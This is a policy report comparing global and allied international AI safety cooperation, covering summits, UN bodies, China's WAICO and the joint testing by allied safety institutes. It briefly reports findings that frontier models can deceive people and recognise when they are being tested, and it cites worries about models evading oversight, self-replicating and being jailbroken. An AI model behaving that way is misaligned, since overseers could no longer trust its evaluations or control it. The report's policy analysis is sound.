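# Global and Allied Layers of International AI Safety Cooperation

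## What are the two layers of AI safety cooperation, and how can their depth be compared?

International cooperation on AI safety is the work governments do together to reduce the harm that advanced artificial intelligence could cause. It has two overlapping layers. The global layer consists of summits, United Nations bodies and declarations, and it involves most of the world's states, including China. The allied layer connects the United States with its allies and close partners, whose governments test AI models jointly, exchange information and sign agreements on rules and supply chains. One might expect the allied layer to be deeper, because allies can usually agree on more than other states can. Checking this requires a measure of depth that applies to both layers.

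Countries cooperate on AI safety mostly because companies in very few countries build the leading systems, while people nearly everywhere use them. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), advanced chips, computing power and AI capability are mainly in the United States and China, and many other countries depend on technology that they neither develop nor fully control. Investment is similarly concentrated. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of $763 billion for total American investment in AI, compared with $97 billion for China and $46 billion for France and Germany combined.

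Access, by contrast, crosses borders easily, as Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out, and so does harm. Kerry and colleagues give the example of protein-folding software, which helps chemists find drugs but could also help someone make a biological weapon. The victims could live outside the developer's country. Economists call such harms externalities, and Geith's *The AI governance regime complex* (2026) attributes the recent rush of international institutions to them. Rival powers also have reason to talk because they fear each other's mistakes. American and Chinese officials have discussed a way to notify each other of serious AI incidents before a misunderstanding grows into a security crisis, but the mechanism was still not working in mid-November 2026, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain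 accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

Much of the safety work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments learn about these models through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. An AI safety institute is a government body that runs such tests. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) still describes the American center as the federal body responsible for evaluating frontier models.

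### Where one layer ends and the other begins

The global layer consists of AI safety agreements and bodies open to all or most states, including China. The allied layer consists of those open only to the United States and its allies and close partners. Most of these countries are Western, but Japan, South Korea and Singapore also belong. Membership alone determines the layer, so a weak allied body still counts as allied.

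On the global side, the AI summits started at Bletchley Park in Britain and moved on to Seoul, Paris and India (Council on Foreign Relations, *The world is trying to govern AI*). The UN has added a panel of scientists, whose first meeting the Secretary-General addressed (UN, *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*), and a yearly dialogue that, according to its organisers, gives every government an equal seat (EIN Presswire, *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*, 2026). The newest body is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025. It has since been founded (Gokce, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, 2026) and sits outside the UN system (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing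 body with 29 founding nations*, 2026).

On the allied side, the safety institutes have a network called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which was named the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's members. Pairs of allies also sign their own agreements, which *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, calls a "responsive layer". Pax Silica, an American initiative on technology supply chains, also belongs on the allied side because its members are allies, though its work may not count as safety.

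| Layer | Body | Members | Founded or first met | Function | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | AI summits | Invited governments; 28 countries at the first, China included | November 2023 | Declarations; an expert report on the science | Carnegie Endowment |
| Global | UN Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | March 2026 | Scientific assessments for governments | UN; EIN Presswire |
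| Global | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Every government | July 2026 | Yearly discussion of AI governance | EIN Presswire |
| Global | WAICO | 29 founding states, among them Russia, Brazil and Indonesia | July 2026 | Cooperation on AI development and governance | Gokce; China Economic Review |
| Allied | G7 Hiroshima Process | The G7 countries | 2023 | Principles and a code of conduct for AI developers | Carnegie Endowment |
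| Allied | US–UK institute partnership | United States, United Kingdom | April 2024 | Cooperation between the two safety institutes | ITU |
| Allied | NAAIMES | Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US | 2024 | Shared methods for evaluating AI | AI Security Institute |
| Allied | Pax Silica | The US, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the UK, as signatories of its November 2026 declaration | December 2025 | Secure supply chains for AI | VOA |

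The boundary between the layers is unclear. Kenya belongs to the institutes' network, whose other members are rich American allies, and it may also belong to WAICO. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* lists Kenya as a founder, but Supercar Blondie is a popular technology website with little authority on treaties, so Kenya's membership needs confirming. India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have signed an American-led supply-chain declaration, although the term "close partners" fits all three only loosely.

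The global layer also has unclear boundaries. The summits work by invitation, and *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) classes both Bletchley and Seoul as clubs. China designed WAICO to be open to any sovereign state, but its founders come mostly from one side. None of the founders on Supercar Blondie's list signed the Pax Silica declaration, and only Kenya belongs to the institutes' network. The proposed notification channel between Washington and Beijing fits neither definition, since it would have only two members and they are not allies.

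The division is still useful because China's participation sorts every row of the table. China has a seat, or can have one, in the global layer's bodies and has none in the allied bodies. Closeness to the United States would sort them far less cleanly.

### Measuring depth

Depth is how much an agreement requires of its members and how much they deliver. Counting signatures or meetings doesn't measure this. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) offers a better starting point by dividing the vague idea of "hard" international law into three properties.

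Obligation means that a rule legally binds the states that accept it. An unconditional duty ranks highest, followed by duties with escape clauses and then treaty provisions under which states need only "endeavor" to do something. Texts whose signatories expressly deny any intention to be bound rank lowest.

Precision is how clearly a rule specifies what a state should do. Abbott and colleagues compare a speed limit of 50 miles per hour with an order not to drive recklessly. The vaguer rule can work in domestic law because judges clarify its meaning over time. Most international agreements have no such judge, so states decide for themselves what vague wording requires, and they tend to be lenient.

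Delegation is the authority that states give a third party to interpret the rules, apply them or settle disputes. It ranges from weak, as in a forum where states bargain and may walk away, to strong, as in a court whose rulings bind them.

These properties can vary independently. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is strong on all of them. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere binds its parties and is quite precise, but it delegates almost nothing to a third party. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West accord on European security, is explicitly non-binding but moderately precise. Abbott and colleagues rank such combinations by obligation first, then delegation, then precision, but they warn against treating the ranking as a strict order. It is therefore more useful to describe where an agreement is strong and where it is weak than to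 give it a total score.

Harder agreements are not always better, because states that disagree or guard their sovereignty closely may achieve more with a soft text than with a treaty they refuse to sign. Soft texts can also harden over time. For example, the 1985 ozone convention was binding but vague, and two years later governments added detailed rules in the Montreal Protocol.

Abbott and colleagues deliberately excluded compliance from their definition so that they could later ask whether harder law makes states more likely to do what they have agreed. A comparison of AI safety cooperation needs to include what members do, because government agencies often cooperate under explicitly non-binding arrangements. On the other three properties alone, two institutes that test a model together every month would score the same as two that have never met. This report therefore adds a fourth property,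 activity, which covers the tests members have run, the information they have exchanged, and the staff and money they have committed.

Activity is an imperfect measure of depth, since a workshop may change nothing. The public record may also well understate what allies do, because allies who share secrets have good reason to keep quiet about it, while UN bodies publish nearly everything. Legal form is an imperfect measure too. Abbott and colleagues distinguish it from the stringency of a rule, and a rule can be binding and precise but trivial. A comparison of depth should therefore consider what an agreement requires before considering how firmly it binds its parties.

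*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) offers another measure, grading countries in five tiers partly by whether they take part in international mechanisms, standards, statements and evaluations. Some of its indicators are good evidence of activity, such as whether a country has issued joint AI safety or security warnings with foreign institutions since 2024, or joined multinational exercises with AI scenarios. But the participation grade depends mostly on whether a country takes part, so a country could raise its grade by joining many weak bodies, whereas the question here is how weak those bodies are.

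Two short texts show how the four properties work. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, governments speak of working together through "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives", a phrase quoted by the Carnegie Endowment. Obligation is low, since no government could bring a legal claim over it. Precision is also low, because the phrase doesn't specify which forums, by when, or to do what, so it is hard to imagine a government breaking the commitment. There is no delegation, since nobody outside the signatories has authority to interpret it. The declaration scores only on activity, because the governments at the summit commissioned an expert report on AI safety and the experts delivered it.

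Abbott and colleagues use Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations as their model of a hard rule. Under it, the archives and documents of a diplomatic mission "shall be inviolable at any time and wherever they may be". The duty is unconditional, and it is in a treaty that states have signed and ratified. It is precise enough that a police officer who forces open an embassy's filing cabinet has plainly broken it. Delegation is weaker, because the clause itself names no court, and an injured state must complain through diplomats or use a dispute procedure that the parties have accepted. Activity cannot be judged from the wording and would have to be assessed by how often police forces violate the rule.

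Binding law on AI also exists. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the European Union's AI Act carries fines for violations. That puts the Act far above Bletchley on obligation. Allied texts are not necessarily as strong. In the Pax Silica declaration of November 2026, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories, who are among Washington's closest partners, declare a "common understanding" and resolve to set up working groups. The declaration is about level with Bletchley on obligation and delegation.

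### Other ways to draw the map

Political scientists call this sort of field a regime complex, meaning a set of partly overlapping institutions that deal with one issue and have no hierarchy among them. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in 2004, writing about plant genetic resources. Climate change is a familiar example. A UN convention, a scientific panel, several funds and the G20 all deal with parts of the problem, and none has authority over the others.

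A 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper applied the idea to AI at length. It expected universal bodies to handle some tasks and minilateral bodies, which are small, selected groups of states, to handle those that require shared values, relevant AI capabilities or speed. It also warned of drawbacks, including gaps, duplication and forum shopping, where a dissatisfied state turns to a friendlier body or creates a new one. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Jonas Tallberg and colleagues, had already found that the field "fits the description of a regime complex". Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) called the existing complex weak and thought that strengthening it was the most realistic way forward. Geith, with Magnus Lundgren and Tallberg, later coded more than a hundred institutions and found that they were concentrated in Europe, with little division of labour.

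*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) makes the sharpest objection. It accepts that the regime complex describes commercial AI but not strategic AI, where it says military programmes, intelligence sharing and export controls belong to opposed security blocs with incompatible aims. This account fits export controls but fits model testing badly, since the institutes' network publishes its evaluation guidance for anyone to read, including China.

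Kerry and colleagues come closest to describing the two layers explicitly. They wrote in February 2025 that like-minded alliances "are positioned to achieve the deepest cooperation" on AI governance, while narrower common ground would constrain wider groups. They based this forecast on geopolitics, but their main picture was of a network of many connected forums rather than two layers. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) makes a similar, more practical argument that global coordination is unrealistic for now, so coordination should start with arrangements such as those between the United States and Britain. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes building both layers, with an international agency and a chip agreement alongside an American-led allied partnership to develop frontier AI.

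Guey and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, have done the most systematic sorting by membership. They coded fifteen bodies and instruments by how widely they admit members and by what they emphasise, using the index

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety),

where each term scores 0, 0.5 or 1. The institutes' network came out at −1.0 and WAICO at +2.0. Western clubs that screen members by shared values leaned towards rights and safety, while WAICO combined an open door with a development agenda, and Guey and colleagues read this as a second pole forming in AI governance. The coding predates WAICO's founding in July 2026, although the mostly developing countries that joined are the ones they expected. The formula has a flaw for present purposes. Because it subtracts safety from development, a body that cares about both can score zero,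 exactly like a body that cares about neither. The UN's panel and dialogue score 0.0. And the index measures what institutions emphasise, which is a different thing from what their members do.

Other accounts describe the field differently. Sabbah and Uziel (2026), in *Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework*, see a single fragmented landscape with a growing risk of duplication. Their "layers" are parts of the technology, from chips to applications, rather than groups defined by membership. Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, describe a split between the US and China, with China building its own institutions. Caixin Global's *The asymmetric fracture of global AI* (2026) limits the split to hardware, because governments can stop chips at a border but model capabilities still spread across it. Brookings'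 *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* defends the view of governance as a network, arguing that well-connected instruments can stay coherent without converging.

Unlike the picture of a contest between poles, the two-layer picture allows for overlapping membership. Every country in the institutes' network also has a seat in the UN dialogue. The two-layer picture accounts less well for regional cooperation in the rest of the world. Bennett School's *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (2025) describes regional forums, representing 62% of the world's economy, that take a practical and flexible approach to AI safety to suit local needs. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations has a guide on AI governance, and the African Union has an AI strategy. Neither organization fits either layer, because neither is open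 to most states or is a group of American allies.

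## What have states agreed to at the global level?

The global layer began with the AI summits, which produced most of what governments have signed on AI safety. The UN bodies came later and have a firmer legal basis, but they mainly produce scientific advice and discussion. WAICO is the only body here that is based on a new treaty, and its members have barely begun to ratify it.

### The summits

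Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union took part, according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). China and the United States both agreed to the declaration, and New Zealand joined in October 2024.

The signatories agreed on surprisingly alarming language for such a mixed group. They warned of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and acknowledged that people might fail to keep AI under control. Their promises were milder. The strongest was to "intensify and sustain our cooperation" on frontier risks, to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times in a short text. Governments also said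 that developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans. The easiest promise for an outsider to check was to meet again in 2024, which governments did.

They also did more than the wording required. The British government told Parliament that it had launched the world's first AI safety institute and that the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead a "State of the Science" report, which later became the International AI Safety Report.

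South Korea and Britain co-chaired the next summit, held in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, and the next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer Ministerial Statement. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the signatories of both. China, which had signed at Bletchley, signed neither. Brazil and Ireland had also signed at Bletchley but did not sign the Ministerial Statement, and Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories.

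The ministers were more specific than the Bletchley signatories had been. They described two kinds of capability that could make a model severely dangerous: meaningfully helping non-state groups that seek chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or replicating without permission. They also planned to work with companies and academics to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. This is probably the strongest commitment governments have made in the summit series, because it has a defined product and a deadline. But it was only a plan, and the Paris statement contained no thresholds.

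Although the Seoul summit was global, the leaders who signed the Seoul Declaration represented only the United States and its allies and close partners, so on membership alone it would count as an allied text. In a statement attached to the declaration, the leaders announced their ambition to build "an international network among key partners" for the science of AI safety. Nine of the eleven signatories now belong to the resulting network of institutes, which is the allied layer's main safety body.

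The same statement lists steps that governments "may" take, including exchanging evaluations and monitoring safety incidents. Progress on incidents has been slow. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it covers had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses by the end of August 2026. The study uses public information, so it could miss confidential channels, but it also found conspicuous gaps in the exchange of risk information across borders.

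The Seoul promise closest to restraint came from companies. Sixteen of them, including firms from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. China's government was on neither list of government signatories, but at least one Chinese company signed the corporate commitments. The companies promised not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. They also agreed to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their frontier models before the Paris summit.

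These commitments are voluntary. Each company sets its own thresholds, and no outside body has the authority to decide that a company has crossed one. But anyone can easily check whether a company has published a framework by a given date, which put some pressure on companies to do so. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had all published one by the Paris summit, although several other signatories had not. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Publishing a framework doesn't prove that a company would cancel a profitable model, and the commitments give governments no way to find out whether it would.

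France hosted the third summit, called the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. About sixty countries and international organisations, including China, signed the closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States declined to sign after arguing against heavy regulation, as did the United Kingdom, which had asked for more on security and practical governance. The statement covered access to AI, jobs, energy use and competitive markets as well as safety. The summit's most concrete result was a platform for public-interest AI, along with a foundation, Current AI, that started with $400 million. Few other summit outcomes have had as much funding, but very little of it was for work on dangerous models.

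India's AI Impact Summit followed in New Delhi in February 2026. Nearly ninety countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration, including China, the United States and the United Kingdom. The declaration has the widest support of any summit text and is among the least demanding. It mostly covers economic growth, skills and access to AI resources, includes safety as one theme among several, and describes voluntary initiatives. The closest of these to joint safety work is a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

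The summits' official name changed with their agenda, from "AI Safety Summit" in 2023 to "AI Impact Summit" in 2026. The agenda had started to change by Seoul, where governments declared safety, innovation and inclusivity to be "inter-related goals". The Seoul ministers gave six numbered paragraphs to safety, four to innovation and three to inclusivity. On a scale from 0 to 2 for emphasis on closing the global development gap, Guey and colleagues gave Bletchley 0 and Seoul 1.

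One explanation is that a larger and poorer group of countries has different priorities. Most of them will never regulate a frontier developer, and they are more interested in getting computing power. But the growth in numbers cannot be the full explanation. Seoul widened the agenda with slightly fewer signatories than Bletchley, and the American government that refused to sign in Paris had different views on regulation from the one that signed in Seoul. Four summits are also too few to establish that having more signatories makes a text vaguer, although the most precise government text came from a summit whose texts China did not sign, and the text with the most signatories is one of the vaguest.

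### The International AI Safety Report

The summits' most durable product is the International AI Safety Report, a book-length review of research that Bengio chairs. At Bletchley, governments wanted a shared, evidence-based understanding of frontier risks and resolved to bring "the best science available" to policymakers, which they have tried to do through the report. An interim version appeared in May 2024, in time for the Seoul ministers to take note of it, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

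Around thirty governments, including China's, nominated experts to an advisory panel for the 2025 edition, as did the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The panel comments on drafts, but Bengio and the independent writers decide what goes in. By contrast, government delegates to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change approve its summaries sentence by sentence. That process is slow, but it makes the summaries harder for governments to disown.

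The report describes what AI systems can do, what harms could follow and how well existing safeguards work. It makes no policy recommendations, mostly for political reasons. Governments said in the Bletchley Declaration that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances", and they would hardly have agreed to let experts tell them all which laws to pass. If the report had recommended licensing AI developers, for example, it would have lost the support of governments that oppose licensing, and they might have rejected its findings on biological weapons too.

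A government can accept every finding in the report and do nothing without breaking a promise. At Seoul, leaders said they intended to use such assessments to "guide and align" their policies, but only "where appropriate". The report therefore gives governments a common reference on the science but leaves the response entirely to them.

### The United Nations

The UN took longer to act. In September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact as part of a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. In the Compact, governments agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and hold a regular intergovernmental dialogue. They settled the terms of both on 26 August 2025 in resolution A/RES/79/325 (UN General Assembly, *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы*, 2025, in Russian).

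General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not require states to do anything about AI, but they do bind the UN's own institutions. This gives the panel and the Dialogue a standing mandate that the summits lack. The summit series could lapse if a future host did not hold one, while ending the UN bodies would require the Assembly to act. However, the resolution limits both bodies to non-military AI, which leaves a large gap in their mandate.

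The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms. Candidates apply through an open call, the Secretary-General recommends a list, and the General Assembly appoints the members. Members must disclose conflicts of interest. The list must be balanced by region and gender, no more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. The nationality rule matters because the leading AI researchers work in so few countries that a panel chosen on publications alone would probably be largely American and Chinese.

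The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, but the appointment of the panel's 40 members in February 2026 was contested. The United States called for opposition, arguing that the UN was exceeding its role. The list was supported by 117 states, with only the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. China and many US allies voted in favour, so the allied layer did not act as a bloc on this question.

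The panel issued a preliminary report shortly before the Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026. Its main warning, quoted in Johnson's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, is that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users". The panel also found that AI was advancing faster than scientists could understand it or governments could adapt. Bengio, who also co-chairs this panel, told delegates that tests had shown frontier models could deceive people and recognise when they were being tested. He saw no sign that progress would slow.

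This is close to what governments had already said at Bletchley, but now a body appointed by most of the world's states has described the risk of catastrophe as real. Governments that never attended a summit had a vote on its members. The body's work overlaps considerably with the International AI Safety Report, and the same person chairs both.

The panel released its first thematic brief, a shorter paper on a single subject, on 21 September 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the brief and urged experts from frontier AI companies and safety institutes to work with the panel (Asianet Newsable, 2026). On the same day, he welcomed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, an appeal led by Finland and Norway. The panel depends on experts' cooperation because it reviews existing research and does not test models itself. Much of the best evidence about unreleased models belongs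 to companies and a few national institutes, and resolution 79/325 gives the panel no power to demand it.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres called for worldwide controls that put safety first, especially children's safety, and named human rights as his second priority. He argued that countries should agree on how to test systems, measure risks and assign responsibility, because incompatible rules raise costs and protect nobody. He also proposed a child safety pledge that would require companies to test any system children can use and to submit to independent oversight.

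The results included an announcement by the Secretary-General that more than 20 countries supported a network to help developing countries build AI capacity, as Johnson reported. The child safety pledge was a proposal for nations to adopt. Under the resolution, the co-chairs summarise the discussion, so governments do not have to negotiate a joint text, but the summary cannot bind them. The next Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027. Its main strength so far is that every government may take part, including the many that no summit host invited in 2023. It would be unreasonable to expect a two-day first meeting of that size to settle testing standards.

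Unlike the General Assembly, the Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member. France convened a Council meeting on AI on 23 September 2026. The speakers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Amodei asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing.

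The governments' replies differed widely. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI to the early atomic age and said the international community must regulate it. Ed Miliband, his British counterpart, promised to make AI central to Britain's 2027 G20 presidency and to seek a single set of global safety standards. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to "constrain it with new global governance structure". Fu Cong, China's ambassador, warned against a "petty us-vs.-them clique" in technology and called for open-source models.

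Britain and the United States are close allies, but they took opposite positions on global standards. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a binding Council resolution, so the Council's unusual power to bind states is of little use on AI while Washington rejects new global structures. None of the speeches on 23 September created an obligation. Miliband's promise is the most worth following, because Britain will hold the G20 presidency and can put the subject on the agenda even if other members object.

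### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

WAICO's 29 founding states signed its agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists them as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones. That makes 29 if China is counted separately. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) names Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Cameroon among the founders. No G7 country was a founder.

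More states signed within weeks, including Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The total later reached 38. Kenya's membership is still uncertain. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) names five of China's fellow founders but not Kenya, though KBC is Kenya's public broadcaster and had good reason to mention it. The omission is only weak evidence against the website that listed Kenya as a founder, since the article is mostly about the Chinese leadership.

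The charter makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists wider international cooperation, better access to AI technology and services, and safe, ethical and trustworthy AI among WAICO's objectives. At the launch, President Xi Jinping presented the organisation as an answer to "the call of the Global South". Guterres, who attended the signing, described WAICO as a "natural development" of an AI governance initiative that Xi proposed in 2023.

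*Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, an article on the Russian business site Klerk.ru, describes WAICO's planned work more fully. WAICO would help countries exchange experience and technology, coordinate their national strategies, run joint research and education projects, and bring AI into industry and medicine. It would treat the UN as the central forum, despite being outside the UN system. These activities are all forms of assistance or coordination, and none would allow WAICO to inspect a developer, set a limit on a model or overrule a member.

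A treaty normally scores high on obligation, but a binding legal form does not make its rules stringent. States that join WAICO accept a legal duty to take part in an organisation, not a legal duty to make AI safer. WAICO could carry out the functions that Klerk.ru lists without testing any dangerous models.

WAICO is also some way from operating. In November 2026, China became the first country to ratify the agreement, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress made the decision and that the organisation was still preparing to become fully operational. Russia's government has since accepted the agreement and instructed its foreign ministry to notify China, according to Tatar-inform's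 *Кабмин РФ принял соглашение о создании всемирной организации по ИИ*. China needs the notice as depositary, the state that keeps the treaty and records who has joined.

Klerk.ru gives 26 November 2026 as the date the agreement enters into force. It gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting the agreement, so the two dates have quite possibly been confused. The agreement has 38 signatories but only two known acceptances, so it is safer to treat it as signed but not clearly in force.

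Guey and colleagues predicted that mostly developing countries would join WAICO and that its membership would overlap little with that of the Global Partnership on AI, founded by mostly advanced democracies. They were largely right about the overlap, although Brazil and Serbia belong to both. They also predicted that WAICO would impose no political test for entry, which is at least consistent with a membership that includes both Brazil and Iran.

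Guey and colleagues also considered whether WAICO would compete with Western clubs, complement the UN or coordinate the positions of developing countries, and they thought that coordination fitted the evidence best. The signing supports their view so far. If developing countries do use WAICO to agree on a common position before UN meetings, it could affect AI safety without running any safety programme, because those countries have most of the votes in the General Assembly. But Guey and colleagues gave WAICO one point out of five for its institutional machinery (a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership), the joint lowest score in their set. The signed agreement should raise the score somewhat, though a budget and a working staff will be better evidence of what WAICO can do.

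### Scores on the four properties

The ratings below are judgements based on the texts and on events up to early December 2026. They cover only AI safety, so money spent on access or skills counts for little. A low score for delegation means outsiders may assess the science but cannot rule on whether anyone has kept a commitment.

| Item | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
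| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Low | Low | None | Medium: the science report and further summits followed |
| Seoul Declaration and Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Low | Medium: risk thresholds, with a target date | None | Medium: no thresholds by Paris, but a network of institutes |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | Low: voluntary, and made by companies | Medium: frameworks due before the Paris summit | None: companies judge themselves | Medium: many large developers published frameworks |
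| Paris statement, 2025 | Low | Low | None | Low: substantial money, little of it for safety |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Low | Low | None | Low |
| International AI Safety Report | Low | Medium: a clear task and regular editions | Low | High: an interim report and two full editions |
| Global Digital Compact, 2024 | Low | Medium: named the bodies to be created | None | Medium: both bodies now exist |
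| UN Scientific Panel on AI | Low for states, though the UN must maintain it | High on membership and procedure | Low | Medium: a preliminary report and a first brief |
| UN Global Dialogue | Low | Low on substance | None | Low: one meeting |
| Security Council meeting, September 2026 | None | None | None | Low: speeches only |
| WAICO | Medium: a treaty, with no known duty to limit AI risks | Low on safety | Low: an organisation with no known power over members | Low: two known acceptances |

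## What do the allied AI safety institutes do together?

The allied institutes test AI models together, which no body in the global layer does. Since November 2024 their network, NAAIMES, has published three joint tests and two guidance documents. Most of this work is about how to test models well, rather than whether any particular model is safe, and none of it obliges a government or a company to act.

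### From Seoul to San Diego

Leaders meeting in Seoul in May 2024 stated their ambition to create the network. The United States hosted the first meeting in San Francisco that November, where delegates pledged $11 million for research on safeguards against fraud and non-consensual deepfakes, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). This was far less than the $400 million that Current AI started with in Paris three months later, but all of it was for reducing specific harms.

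Of the network's ten members, all except Kenya had signed the Seoul statement.

The network's members met in San Diego in December 2025, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS. They removed "safety institutes" from the network's name and made Britain its coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain has since led the drafting of guidance, but the role gives it no authority over the other members.

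### A joint test, step by step

The first joint test was a small pilot, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes as a proof of concept. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran it on Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, using three benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which reconstructs each institute's role from public documents, reports that the American institute ran a general-knowledge test in 14 languages and that the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. Other members gave "input", but the pilot report doesn't name them.

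Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next joint test. The main strand, under Singapore, tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages, while Britain led a separate strand on cybersecurity. Members presented early results in Paris in February 2025, in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. It came out in January 2026 but covers the same exercise, so it is not evidence of new testing under the network's new name.

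The institutes first chose Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They then chose five kinds of harm: privacy breaches, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property violations, and jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safety rules. They took 699 English prompts from existing datasets. Some were requests for harmful help, and others were innocent requests that looked similar.

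The institutes then translated the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, using machine translation and human translators, and native speakers checked the results. This produced more than 6,000 new prompts, although some languages got only part of the set.

Translating a test literally can make it invalid. The Canadian team, which handled Cantonese, found that the translation software often confused it with Mandarin. The team also had to decide which country's law applied. One prompt about copyright used T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the poem's copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so it would not have been wrong for a model to help someone copy it there.

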